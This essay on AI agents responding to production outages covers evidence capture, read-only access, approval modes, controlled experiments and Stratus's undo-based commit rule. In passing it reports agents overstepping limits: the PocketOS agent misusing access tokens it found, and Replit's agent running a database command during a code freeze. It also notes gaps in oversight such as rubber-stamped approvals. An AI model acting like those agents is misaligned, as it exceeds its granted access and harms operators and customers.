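The first drawback of recording the system's state is the time it takes. *KEP-2008* warns that a checkpoint takes longer the more memory a container uses, and the default limit is two minutes. *KEP-5823* adds that the pod's containers freeze during the checkpoint, so customers have to wait. Kubernetes suspends its health checks meanwhile, to avoid killing a pod that is only frozen. But other components may delete the pod if Kubernetes reports it as not ready, and reporting it as ready sends customers' requests to a service that can't answer. Whether there is time for a checkpoint during an outage depends on how much harm each minute does.

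Capturing state also adds load to a system that already has problems. A checkpoint writes every page of the container's memory to the machine's disk, and the current version doesn't compress it. *KEP-2008* warns that too many checkpoints could fill the disk, at which point Kubernetes would mark the machine as unhealthy. An agent investigating a full disk could make the outage worse by saving its evidence to that disk.

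Memory can also contain secrets. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* warns that a checkpoint usually contains all private data in the container's memory and possibly its encryption keys, and that anyone who owns a transferred copy can read them. For checkout, this could include card numbers and the database password. If the agent reads the dump, those secrets may go to the company that hosts its model. The agent could also find access tokens in the dump, like the one the PocketOS agent misused. It would be safer to let the agent trigger a memory dump but not open it, and have an engineer who already has access to such data read it.

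Checkpoints also accumulate in storage, especially when alerts trigger them automatically. A service that uses 8 GB of memory and has twenty alerts a month would produce about 160 GB of uncompressed checkpoints. Kubernetes doesn't yet delete old ones by itself, so somebody has to set a limit.

### The minimum for the checkout incident

The checkout agent needed very little. It could have done the following in well under a minute:

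1. Save the time and the pool's counts of used, idle and waiting connections.
2. Save the database's rows for checkout, using a separate connection because the pool has none to spare.
3. Save three thread dumps, a few seconds apart.
4. Read the pool's counts and the database rows again.
5. Save the log since the first timeout, the pool's settings and the version of checkout that was running.

The second step is one query, assuming that the service logs in to the database as "checkout":

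```sql
SELECT now(), pid, client_port, state, state_change, query_start
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'checkout';
```

It leaves out the query text, which may contain customers' details. If the connections turn out to be active, the agent can collect the text before it restarts anything.

With the pool full, the results would separate three explanations:

| Explanation | Database rows | Thread dumps |
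|---|---|---|
| Connection leak | Idle for many minutes | Requests queue for a connection; no thread is using one |
| Slow database | Active | Ten threads wait for the database |
| Slow payment provider | Idle since each request began waiting | Ten threads wait for the provider |

The agent would not have needed to think of the payment provider beforehand, because the thread dumps would have shown which function was waiting for the provider.

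A heap dump, a checkpoint and a disk snapshot would have taken longer without separating these explanations any better, and the first two could have exposed card numbers. The minimum capture doesn't identify the leaking line of code. If the rows and threads indicate a leak, an engineer can turn on HikariCP's leak warning when the service restarts, and the next connection held too long will produce a log entry showing where the code borrowed it.

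## Decide when the agent may make its first change

Saving the state of the checkout service would have taken less than a minute, but a full diagnosis might take most of an hour, and customers can't pay in the meantime. Somebody has to decide how long an agent may investigate before it repairs anything. Many experienced engineers would tell it to start repairing almost at once.

### The case for restoring service first

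Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should first get the system working as well as they can, and ignore the instinct to start by looking for the root cause, because finding the cause doesn't help users if the system fails in the meantime. Engineers might divert traffic from a broken cluster to healthy ones, drop traffic to stop the failure from spreading, or switch off some subsystems to lighten the load. Novice pilots are similarly taught to fly the plane first and troubleshoot second.

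That advice is about ten years old, but Google's engineers still follow it. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes measuring outages in "bad customer minutes" and stopping them "often before we even know why it broke". Responders choose from a fixed set of standard mitigations, such as restarting, rolling back, adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere. Some outages may not have a single cause, so an agent that waits to find a broken component before acting could wait indefinitely. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to safety engineering for major outages in which no component failed.

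In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Stratus agent, which later took part in the SREGym tests. They argue that root cause analysis is "not on the critical path of mitigation" and that engineers usually do it offline. An operator can move jobs off a faulty machine without knowing which part failed. Rebooting a faulty program or reverting a recent change can also work without a diagnosis.

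In many outages, it makes sense for an agent to act before it knows the cause. If one machine in fifty is failing, moving its work elsewhere helps customers whatever is wrong with the machine. The agents in SREGym also often repaired systems that they had misdiagnosed.

The need to act before a full diagnosis doesn't rule out saving the evidence first, and Google adds that engineers can preserve logs and other evidence while they restore service. Some emergency measures also preserve evidence. Diverting traffic from a broken cluster relieves customers and leaves the cluster available for inspection. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so its staff had no time for a diagnosis, but switching the router off would have stopped the losses without uninstalling anything, and staff could later have compared the seven good servers with the bad one.

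### What a quick repair can miss

A repair that doesn't fix the cause may have to be repeated. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, contains an example, perhaps unintentionally. An alert reports high memory use on a service called prod-api. The agent finds that memory has climbed for two hours to 94%, with no recent deployments, and recalls that a restart "resolved" a similar problem on 15 January. It recommends another restart. After someone approves it, memory use falls to 42% and the agent declares the incident resolved.

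If this is the same fault, the January restart didn't fix it. Nobody in the example saves a heap dump, so whoever receives the third alert will know no more about the cause than the agent did at the second. Microsoft made up the example for a manual, so it shows how a record of successful restarts can become the reason for another restart, but not how often this happens.

A quick repair can also be the wrong one. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Google's Gemini model recommended a restart, the engineer approved it, and the restart failed. The agent then found that the affected job was the only one failing in its group of machines, which suggested a fault in the job's own program or settings. Once the engineer told it where to look, the agent found an error in a recent configuration change in less than two minutes. Checking recent changes first would probably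 have made the restart unnecessary.

SREGym's agents also repaired the system much more often when their diagnosis was right, although this may be partly because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Stratus runs its diagnosis agent first and passes the findings to its repair agent.

A third problem arises with failures that outlast their trigger, such as the retry storm in SREGym. Suppose a faulty release slows a service for a minute and sets off retries that keep it overloaded. An agent that rolls back the release will see no improvement, because the retries continue. It may then conclude that the release was harmless and change something else. The fix is to reduce traffic. The agent can find this out without knowing the root cause, but it does need to check how many of the incoming requests are retries.

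### What two minutes are worth

A hypothetical example shows how to weigh the delay against the evidence. Suppose an outage costs $5,000 a minute. Saving the system's state takes 2 minutes, and a full diagnosis takes 45. If engineers have the evidence, there is a 10% chance that the fault will return and cause another $300,000 of damage. If the agent destroys the evidence, they may never fix the fault, and the chance rises to 50%.

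Capturing the state costs 2 × $5,000 = $10,000 and saves (0.5 − 0.1) × $300,000 = $120,000 on average, so it is well worth doing. Delaying the repair for a full diagnosis isn't worthwhile, because it costs 45 × $5,000 = $225,000 to save the same $120,000.

In general, a delay of *t* minutes is worthwhile if

*c* × *t* < Δ*p* × *R*,

where *c* is the cost of the outage per minute, Δ*p* is how much losing the evidence raises the chance of a recurrence, and *R* is the cost of a recurrence. The table changes one input at a time and compares each delay with repairing immediately.

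| Input | Assumed value | Capture stops being worthwhile | Full diagnosis becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the outage per minute | $5,000 | Above $60,000 | Below about $2,700 |
| Length of the delay | 2 or 45 minutes | Above 24 minutes | Below 24 minutes |
| Rise in the chance of recurrence | 40 points | Below 3.3 points | Above 75 points |
| Cost of a recurrence | $300,000 | Below $25,000 | Above $562,500 |

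Capture would be worthwhile even if these guesses were far off. If the saved data contained the decisive fact only one time in ten, capture would still save $12,000 on average, which is more than its $10,000 cost.

The first row of the table can mislead, though. At $5,000 a minute, $300,000 is the cost of one more hour of outage. If a recurrence is expensive mainly because the service goes down again, a higher cost per minute raises the cost of the delay and the recurrence in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the decision. The choice is then between 2 minutes of outage now and an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes later. The $60,000 limit applies only when the cost of a recurrence is fixed, for instance by a contract penalty.

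A full diagnosis has to be better than capture as well as immediate repair. If the capture keeps everything the engineers need, they can diagnose the fault after service returns, and waiting for a diagnosis adds 43 minutes of outage ($215,000) for no benefit. Waiting makes sense when the repair is dangerous. Suppose an agent plans to delete a database volume that appears to be a spare copy. If there is a 15% chance that the deletion destroys $2 million worth of customer data, and a diagnosis would cut that to 2%, waiting prevents an average of $260,000 in losses. An agent should therefore need much less diagnosis before restarting a service than before deleting anything.

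Faster diagnosis also changes the cost comparison. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that an agent investigating an alarm for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, posted its diagnosis after 13 minutes and 35 seconds. At $5,000 a minute, waiting that long would cost about $68,000. If a diagnosis that fast preserved the same evidence, waiting for it would be better than restarting immediately, but would still cost about $58,000 more than a two-minute capture.

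Sometimes capturing evidence doesn't delay the repair, because the repair has to wait anyway. Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge an alert, according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Alert, a read-only Google system that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and uses about two minutes of this time to collect measurements, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents. Much of that is stored telemetry, which would survive a restart. The system would be more useful if, in the same two minutes, it also saved things that a restart erases, such as open connections and thread dumps.

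### Withholding permission to write

Withholding an agent's permission to make changes until it has investigated is more reliable than telling it to look before acting, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. Replit's agent, for example, ran a database command during a code freeze.

The Kiro team uses a program that watches the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket, with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, according to Somarouthu. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. In the 13-minute investigation, the agent looked into a model's responses that had been stalling partway through. It ruled out all but two of the explanations it had considered, a bug in production and a problem with scaling capacity. The on-call engineer then only had to choose between escalating the ticket and fixing the bug.

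Another of the team's cases shows how much an agent can learn without changing anything. An alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where the request was sent, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups of servers. The other groups had no errors. It then used its read-only access to check whether the groups had unequal quotas, which led to a hidden bug in another team's system. Adding capacity, a natural response to the alarm, might have hidden that pattern.

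A post on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page describes a similar arrangement for developers, in which a debugging agent for Microsoft's container service asks permission before it reads and can propose fixes but can't change anything. The agent's workspace disappears when the session ends, leaving only a transcript, which the developer needs to download to keep evidence for a later review.

Read-only credentials help only if the agent can't find better ones, as the PocketOS agent did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that agents should never work with their developers' standing credentials. Each agent should have its own identity and receive only the access it needs, when it needs it. But a role that can only view the cluster may be too strict, because taking a thread dump usually requires running a command inside the container. A tool that can only take the dump solves this problem.

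### Separating diagnosis from repair

A company can also assign diagnosis and making changes to different agents. In Stratus, the detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A third agent makes changes, a fourth undoes them, and ordinary program code controls which agent runs next. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

AWS describes an arrangement that keeps the agents further from the live system. One agent investigates and writes a mitigation plan. A second, the command-line version of Kiro, turns the plan into a code change on a separate branch. The live system doesn't change until a developer reviews the code and approves its deployment.

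This division creates a new weakness, because the repairing agent may see only a summary of what the first agent found. Kim and colleagues studied a similar handoff between the two agents in their OpenRCA tests. When they made the agents exchange code, full output and error messages as well as summaries, communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points. The number of completely correct diagnoses rose only from 0 to 2 out of 41 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too small a gain to prove much. Passing on the raw evidence is still sensible, since it also lets the repairing agent notice when the first agent's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

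### Asking a person first

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent needs approval from one of its administrators before it changes Azure infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and new agents default to it. But incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of alert, default to Autonomous, so a team that follows the recommendation has to change that setting.

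Administrators can add rules for particular tools. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* lists separate tools for reading from and writing to Kubernetes, so a rule can treat them differently:

| Rule for a tool | In Review mode | In Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ask | Waits for a person | Runs without asking |
| Allow | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |

In Autonomous mode, the agent doesn't ask before a restart, even if an administrator has set restarts to "ask". An "allow" rule also overrides "ask", and any user can add one for a single conversation. A rule that blocks delete commands in the shell doesn't cover deletions made by a Python script.

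These safeguards protect resources more than evidence. Microsoft blocks the agent from running any delete command, but the agent can restart a service once someone clicks Approve, or without approval in Autonomous mode. Restarting the failing service may harm a diagnosis far more than deleting an unused resource.

People may also approve whatever the agent suggests. According to slides from a talk at USENIX's SREcon26 conference, human oversight doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. The slide includes no data to support this, but it's plausible for an engineer just woken by an alert. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds that the team consistently approves. If those approvals were careless, the agent would gain permanent permission to make the same kinds of changes without approval.

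A better request for approval would give the engineer something to check. tianpan.co's *Let the Agent Answer the Page First* (2026) proposes that an agent back every claim with a link that an engineer can verify in under thirty seconds. For a restart, the request should also list what the agent has saved, what the restart will erase, and which explanations are still possible. The prod-api request included none of this, only three facts that were all compatible with several causes.

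Software can enforce part of this. AWS's framework for controlling agents includes capturing the state before an action, although the purpose is to let operators recover from a bad action. In Azure SRE Agent, administrators can write hooks, checks that run before a tool call. A hook could block any restart until a recent capture exists and its files aren't empty. Hooks need care, because one that returns "allow" overrides every other rule, including a global "deny".

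### Writing down the rival explanations

The agent should also write a short list of rival explanations, with a prediction for each, before it asks to change anything. For the memory alert on prod-api, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | What the agent should find before a restart | What a restart would do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Memory climbs even when traffic is steady, and one kind of object keeps multiplying | Memory falls |
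| Cache filling up | Memory levels off at the cache's size limit | Memory falls |
| Heavier traffic | Memory rises and falls with the number of requests | Memory falls, at least at first |

The last column shows that a successful restart doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The middle column lists what the agent should check. Those checks might also show that no repair is necessary, since a cache that has reached its limit may be working as intended.

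Such lists don't correct every kind of error. In the OpenRCA experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, writing out hypotheses broadened the agent's search but didn't stop it from misreading the results. Newer models may do better. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents need outside checks that compare their interpretations with the raw data, but the researchers didn't test any such checks.

An agent can make such a check possible by writing predictions that a simple program can test. If it predicts that "the connections will look leaked," it is free to see what it expects. It could instead predict that at least eight of the ten connections will have been idle for more than a minute, which a few lines of code can test by counting rows. This wouldn't help if the agent chose the wrong prediction.

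### Reads that change the system

All these methods rely on reads being harmless, but commands that look like reads can change the system or destroy evidence. Somarouthu calls reads "safe, reversible", which is a fair description of most of them.

A connectivity test opens a real connection, so if a database is near its connection limit, the test may use one of the last available connections. Repeated login attempts with the wrong password can lock an account that the application needs.

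Commands that run inside a container use its memory and processor time. If a service is already at 94% of its memory limit, a diagnostic tool could push it over the limit, and the system might kill the process the agent wanted to inspect. Database queries can also be risky. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary SELECT statement can call a function that ends another session, so a rule that permits everything starting with SELECT could let an agent close the ten connections it was supposed to examine.

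Raising the log level is a configuration change, although engineers often think of it as observation. Google warns that verbose logging can make a slow service slower. Verbose logging can also erase older evidence. If a service's log limits normally leave room for 50 minutes of history, a tenfold increase in log volume cuts that to five minutes.

Agents can damage their own investigations too. In one set of 41 OpenRCA tasks, Kim and colleagues found that two ended in a crash because the agent had filled its working memory, for example by reloading data. The crashes ended the analysis but left the telemetry intact on disk. A monitor prevented these crashes by stopping the agent's code before memory ran out and giving the agent the reason.

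It's better to classify a command by its effects than by its name. An agent can run most reads freely, but it should save short-lived evidence before it runs commands inside the failing container. It should also treat changing the log level as a write.

Counting reads doesn't measure the quality of an investigation either, as the SREGym results showed. Reads made up 96.9% of the Kiro agent's calls partly because its accounts were read-only, so it could do little else. The other 3% or so may be as harmless as ticket updates, but if an agent has more access, a single restart among a hundred reads could destroy evidence that all of them missed.

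### When the agent may stop looking

Instead of a number of reads or a level of confidence, the rule for ending the observation phase can depend on a discriminating test:

1. Save the minimum capture. If the damage is spreading too fast for that, first stop it in a way that leaves the failing part intact, such as diverting traffic.
2. List the plausible explanations, the repair that each one calls for, and a prediction that could rule it out.
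3. Run the quickest safe read whose result could change the choice of repair, and compare the raw result with the predictions.
4. Make the first change when all the remaining explanations call for the same repair, or when a time limit set in advance runs out.

The fourth step lets the agent act without knowing the root cause. If two explanations remain and moving traffic to another cluster is the right response to both, the agent doesn't need to choose between them first. The Kiro agent's two remaining explanations required different responses, so under this rule it was not yet ready to repair anything, and handing the decision to an engineer was reasonable.

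In the checkout incident, the explanations require different repairs, since a restart won't speed up a slow payment provider. Under this rule, the agent should check the database rows and thread dumps before restarting.

The same costs can set the time limit. At $5,000 a minute, a three-minute test costs $15,000. If a wrong repair would prolong the outage by 20 minutes, at a cost of $100,000, the test is worth running only if it lowers the chance of a wrong repair by more than 15 percentage points. When no remaining test meets that standard, the agent should try the most promising repair and record the cause as unknown, rather than report the explanation it was considering when time ran out.

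Sometimes the possible explanations differ only in how the system would respond to a change, so no safe read can tell them apart. In that case, the agent has to use its first change as the test.

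## Make each change a test, and reverse it

An agent that changes a system as a test needs to record the change carefully. Google advises engineers to note what ideas they had, which tests they ran and what they saw. Making changes systematically also helps them return the system to its earlier state instead of leaving it in "an unknown hodge-podge configuration".

### One change at a time

For an agent, the procedure could look like this:

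1. Write down what each explanation predicts, and how large the effect should be.
2. Save whatever it will take to reverse the change.
3. Change one thing, preferably on a replica or for a small share of traffic.
4. Leave a comparable part of the system untouched as a control.
5. Wait for a period chosen in advance.
6. Record the result, even if nothing happened.
7. Reverse the change and check whether the old behaviour returns.

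The checkout restart had no control. If the shop had been running two copies of checkout, each with its own pool of ten connections, and both pools had filled up, an agent that couldn't read the database's rows could have restarted one copy and left the other as a control.

| Explanation | Restarted copy | Untouched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Connection leak | Recovers | Stays stuck |
| Slow database, still slow | Fills up again | Stays stuck |
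| Slow database, slow spell ends | Recovers | Recovers |

The restarted copy recovers in both the first and third cases, so the agent needs the untouched copy to tell them apart. The untouched copy also keeps its stuck connections, which an engineer can inspect later. However, customers sent to that copy keep running into the failure. The agent could reduce the harm by sending new customers to the restarted copy.

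A single edit can also contain a hidden second change. For example, raising a memory limit restarts the service, and the restart may cause the recovery. A better control here is a copy that the agent restarts without changing the limit.

Controls can fail when the two copies share something. If the agent reduces retries on one copy, their shared database gets less traffic, and both copies may improve. The comparison would then show no difference even though the change helped.

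Replicas have similar problems. Google warns about confounding factors, such as a firewall that accepts only certain addresses, which can make a test fail from an engineer's workstation when it would succeed from the server. A replica with a different address or an almost empty database could also mislead an agent.

The waiting period depends on how often the fault appears. If outages come at random about every three days, there is a 37% chance of three quiet days after a useless change, and a 5% chance of nine. For a fault that affects a fraction of requests, the number of requests matters more. If 4% of requests fail and the agent predicts that its change will halve this, it needs about 1,100 requests to each of the changed and unchanged copies for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the changed copy gets one request a second, that takes about 19 minutes,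 which may be too long during an outage.

### Three changes at once

Suppose a shop's search page is timing out. An agent restores last week's settings, doubles the service's memory and turns off a panel of recommended products, and the timeouts stop.

If an agent made three changes and at least one of them mattered, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible sets of effective changes: each change alone, each pair, and all three together. With five changes, there would be 31.

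The agent can still sort this out by reversing one change at a time, and putting each back before it reverses the next:

| What fixed the page | Reverse the settings | Reverse the memory | Reverse the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings alone | Errors return | No effect | No effect |
| Settings and memory, both needed | Errors return | Errors return | No effect |
| Settings or memory, either enough | No effect | No effect | No effect |

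The last row looks the same as a page that recovered by itself. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to reverse the settings and the memory together.

Making changes one at a time from the start has the opposite weakness. If the page needs both the old settings and the extra memory, neither change works alone, and an agent that reverses each failed attempt will conclude that both ideas were wrong. Google notes that several factors may jointly cause a failure that none would cause alone. So if no single change works, the agent should try pairs of changes, ideally on a replica.

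### Agents tend to change several things

Language models don't reliably experiment this way. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-70B, an older open model, has to work out how four numbers, A to D, determine a fifth, E. It first sets them to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and E is 14. It then raises all four by one, gets 26, and suggests "a possible additive relationship". It changes all four again and gets 12.

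All three results fit the formula E = A × B + C × D, but they also fit many other formulas. Under this one, raising only A from 1 to 2 would have added 2 to E, and raising only C would have added 4, so the agent would have had a specific effect to explain after each change. Because A and B are joint causes, it would still have needed to repeat the change in A with a different value of B to find that they multiply.

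*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in mathematics and machine learning, includes the rule "One Variable per Experiment". It warns that agents are often prone to combining a successful change with a new idea in the next experiment. A repair agent could easily do the same after a partial recovery.

Giving an agent more chances to test doesn't necessarily lead it to run controlled experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), an agent runs experiments to work out a causal structure. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%. But even at the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes, and at smaller budgets it never did. At the small budget, 90% of its errors came from never testing a possible cause, while at the large one, 81% came from testing a cause without holding the others fixed.

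Restricting the tool worked better. When the researchers limited how much testing the agent could do in a single call, the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and exactly correct answers rose from 21% to 64%. Under the tight limit, the choice among three prompts made no detectable difference. This suggests that a repair tool could accept one change at a time and refuse the next until the agent has recorded the result, although the researchers didn't test agents on failing services.

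### Reversing a change to test it

Reversing a change is a good test when a fault comes and goes. Suppose a payment service has intermittent timeouts. When the fault is present, it has a 30% chance of clearing by itself within ten minutes, and when it is absent, it has a 10% chance of returning by itself in the same time.

An agent lowers the limit on simultaneous requests, and the timeouts stop. It restores the old limit and they come back. It lowers the limit again and they stop again. If the limit has no effect and the windows are independent, the chance of this whole sequence is

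0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

Suppose the agent starts out 50% confident that the limit matters, and that the sequence is certain if it does:

| Result so far | Chance of this if the limit has no effect | Probability that the limit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts stop | 30% | 77% |
| They return on reversal | 3% | 97% |
| They stop again | 0.9% | 99% |

In this example, the fault's return is the most informative step because faults seldom return on their own. It multiplies the odds by ten, compared with about three for each recovery.

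Reversal also helps protect an agent that tries many changes from mistaking a coincidence for a fix. If it tries five useless changes, there is an 83% chance that the timeouts will stop after at least one of them, but only about a 4% chance that at least one will pass the full three-step test. One good result is weak evidence, as it is with a flaky software test, which can pass or fail on the same code.

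The 0.9% figure is valid only if the windows are independent. If a backup slows the database for ten minutes out of every twenty, the timeouts could start and stop in time with the agent's changes by coincidence. Varying the waiting times would help, and so would a control copy, because a backup would affect both copies at once.

When an agent reverses a change that worked, it deliberately brings the fault back. That may be acceptable if the fault affects 5% of search requests, but not if it corrupts orders. An agent also can't reverse a restart, so it has to rely on a control copy instead. And a reversal may not fully restore the old conditions. For instance, if the service built up a useful cache while the lower limit was in force, the timeouts may not return after the agent restores the old limit.

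### Transactional No-Regression

Stratus, the repair agent from the SREGym tests, has a formal rule for reversing changes, which Chen and colleagues call *Transactional No-Regression*. In databases, a transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all get undone. "No regression" means that the agent's repairs should never leave the system worse off than before.

To decide whether a system is worse off, Stratus needs a measure of severity. For a system state *s*, this is

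μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service agreements and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive numbers. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 2, a system with three alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

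The rule relies on three assumptions. First, only one agent at a time may change the system, so a lock gives either the mitigation agent or the undo agent exclusive access. Second, undo restores the saved state exactly. Third, a transaction contains at most *K* commands, which limits how long an agent can hold the lock. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20, because agents in their tests improved little beyond about 15 steps.

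Each repair attempt then goes through three stages:

1. **Checkpoint.** The mitigation agent records the state before its first command.
2. **Execute.** It runs its commands in order.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system is still running and its severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them all.

Stratus compares severity only at the beginning and end because good repairs often make things worse for a while. Chen and colleagues give some illustrative figures:

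| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 |

Stratus records the agent's changes in a stack and undoes the newest first. Each entry contains a command, the object it changed and that object's earlier state. In one example, the agent deletes a pod and then edits the same deployment twice. Stratus reverses the second edit, then the first, and then recreates the pod. If it reversed the first edit before the second, it could leave the deployment as it was between the two edits. Stratus rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. If the agent tries to delete a file, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume instead.

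The proof of the rule is by induction. Let *b* be the severity when Stratus detects the failure. The claim is that every state between transactions has a severity of at most *b*. This is true at the start. A read doesn't change the state, a committed transaction ends with a severity no higher than it began with, and an aborted transaction returns to the state it began in. So if the claim is true before any step, it is also true after it.

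The argument is valid, but its assumption that only the agent can change the system is a strong one for a live service. Traffic can surge while the agent is reading a log, and the lock doesn't stop engineers or Kubernetes itself from making changes. Customers are also affected by what happens during a transaction. In the third repair above, severity doubled to 30 before Stratus undid the damage, although the record of states between transactions shows a steady 15.

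### How well undo and retry work

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on two live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using models that are now old. With GPT-4o, it fixed 9 of 13 AIOpsLab problems (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. It fixed 9 of 18 ITBench problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent.

They also tested versions of Stratus with parts removed:

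| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab repaired | ITBench repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| No retry | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo helped little. Only two of the 13 first attempts worked, and retrying from the state the failed attempt left solved just one more problem. Chen and colleagues infer that failed repairs made the systems harder to repair. This fits the concern about lost baselines, but the experiment measured repairs rather than diagnoses. It was also small, and its results were sensitive to the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 lowered the success rate from 69% to 51%.

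Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing pods removed the injected fault, because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the replacement pods. The agent therefore had little need for undo in those problems. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, usually persist after a restart.

Retrying also takes time. Stratus averaged 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 73 seconds when it had only one attempt. It retried at least once in more than 80% of problems and at least five times in more than 30%.

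*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let agents return to an earlier checkpoint during 82 long engineering tasks. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, these agents completed more tasks than agents that continued from the current state or started again from the beginning. The system restores the agent's files and earlier conversation, but adds a summary of what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt, such as which hypotheses it had ruled out. A repair agent also needs this summary, because an agent that forgets a failed test may run it again.

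Stratus had mixed results on SREGym in 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no added noise, it had the highest repair rate of any agent, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry. But Claude Code, using the same model, had a rate of 75.6%, and a three-point gap over 270 runs could easily be due to chance. With added noise, Stratus's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. Clark and colleagues report that Stratus often ran out of time in noisy runs. Noise could also have interfered with its commit rule, since an unrelated disturbance can raise the severity just after a good repair, but they don't report whether this happened.

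The number of repair attempts shows when Stratus persisted after a wrong diagnosis:

| Model and condition | Attempts after a right diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, quiet | 1.88 | 3.82 | 61.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, noise | 1.55 | 1.61 | 44.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, quiet | 1.79 | 1.90 | 21.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, noise | 1.56 | 1.51 | 24.6% |

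In the first row, Stratus made twice as many attempts when its diagnosis was wrong as when it was right, and it recovered from the largest share of wrong diagnoses. It also ran an average of 66 read commands after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a right one, so it seems to have kept investigating between attempts. In the other three rows, the number of attempts hardly depended on whether the diagnosis was right. Undo makes it safer to keep trying, but an agent still has to notice that it was wrong and have enough time to try again.

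### What the rule leaves open

The commit rule keeps any repair that doesn't increase severity, even if the repair didn't do what the agent expected. If an agent raises a memory limit that has nothing to do with the failure, severity stays at 15, and the rule keeps the edit because 15 ≤ 15. After several such attempts, the system could contain unnecessary changes that the next engineer has to explain.

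Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule than this formal one in their experiments. They describe Stratus as returning to the original state before each new attempt, which would remove the useless edits of failed attempts. Useless edits within a successful attempt would remain, because a transaction may contain up to 20 commands and Stratus checks the severity only at the end. It could therefore keep several useless commands along with one that worked.

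Under this rule, an agent can also mistake the effect of a simultaneous event for the effect of its own change. Suppose an edit by Stratus triggers two new alerts while an unrelated fault ends, clearing three others. If all alerts count equally, the total falls by one and Stratus keeps the harmful edit. This could happen often in SRE-Marathon, where a fault ends roughly every minute. A control copy would help, but the rule doesn't require one.

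The choice of measurements matters too. Stratus checks more than the number of alerts before it stops. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so Stratus kept working. After it corrected the file, all 120 test requests succeeded. But none of these checks measures lost evidence, so the checkout restart would have passed them all and the rule would have committed it.

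### A stricter rule

An agent could follow a stricter rule and reverse every change whose predicted effect did not appear. Before acting, it would state the prediction and a deadline, for example that memory use will fall below 70% within five minutes. It would keep the change only if the prediction came true in time and severity didn't rise. The proof above would still hold, because the stricter rule only adds reversals, and a reversal returns the system to a state that already satisfied the limit.

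In the memory-limit example, the agent would have to predict that the edit would make the failing requests recover. When they didn't, it would revert the edit. The record would then contain a failed prediction, which is evidence against the memory theory. To avoid mixing changes, each transaction should contain one change that can have an effect by itself, even if it takes several commands to make.

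The most direct drawback of reversing each change is a longer outage. At $5,000 a minute, an agent that tries three useless changes and spends two minutes reversing each one adds $30,000 to the outage's cost. Reversing a change to a deployment also replaces its pods again, which customers may notice, and erases any evidence in the memory of the pods the change created. The agent could save outage time by postponing the reversals until service is back, but the changes would then be mixed together, and the agent would have to separate them as described for the search page.

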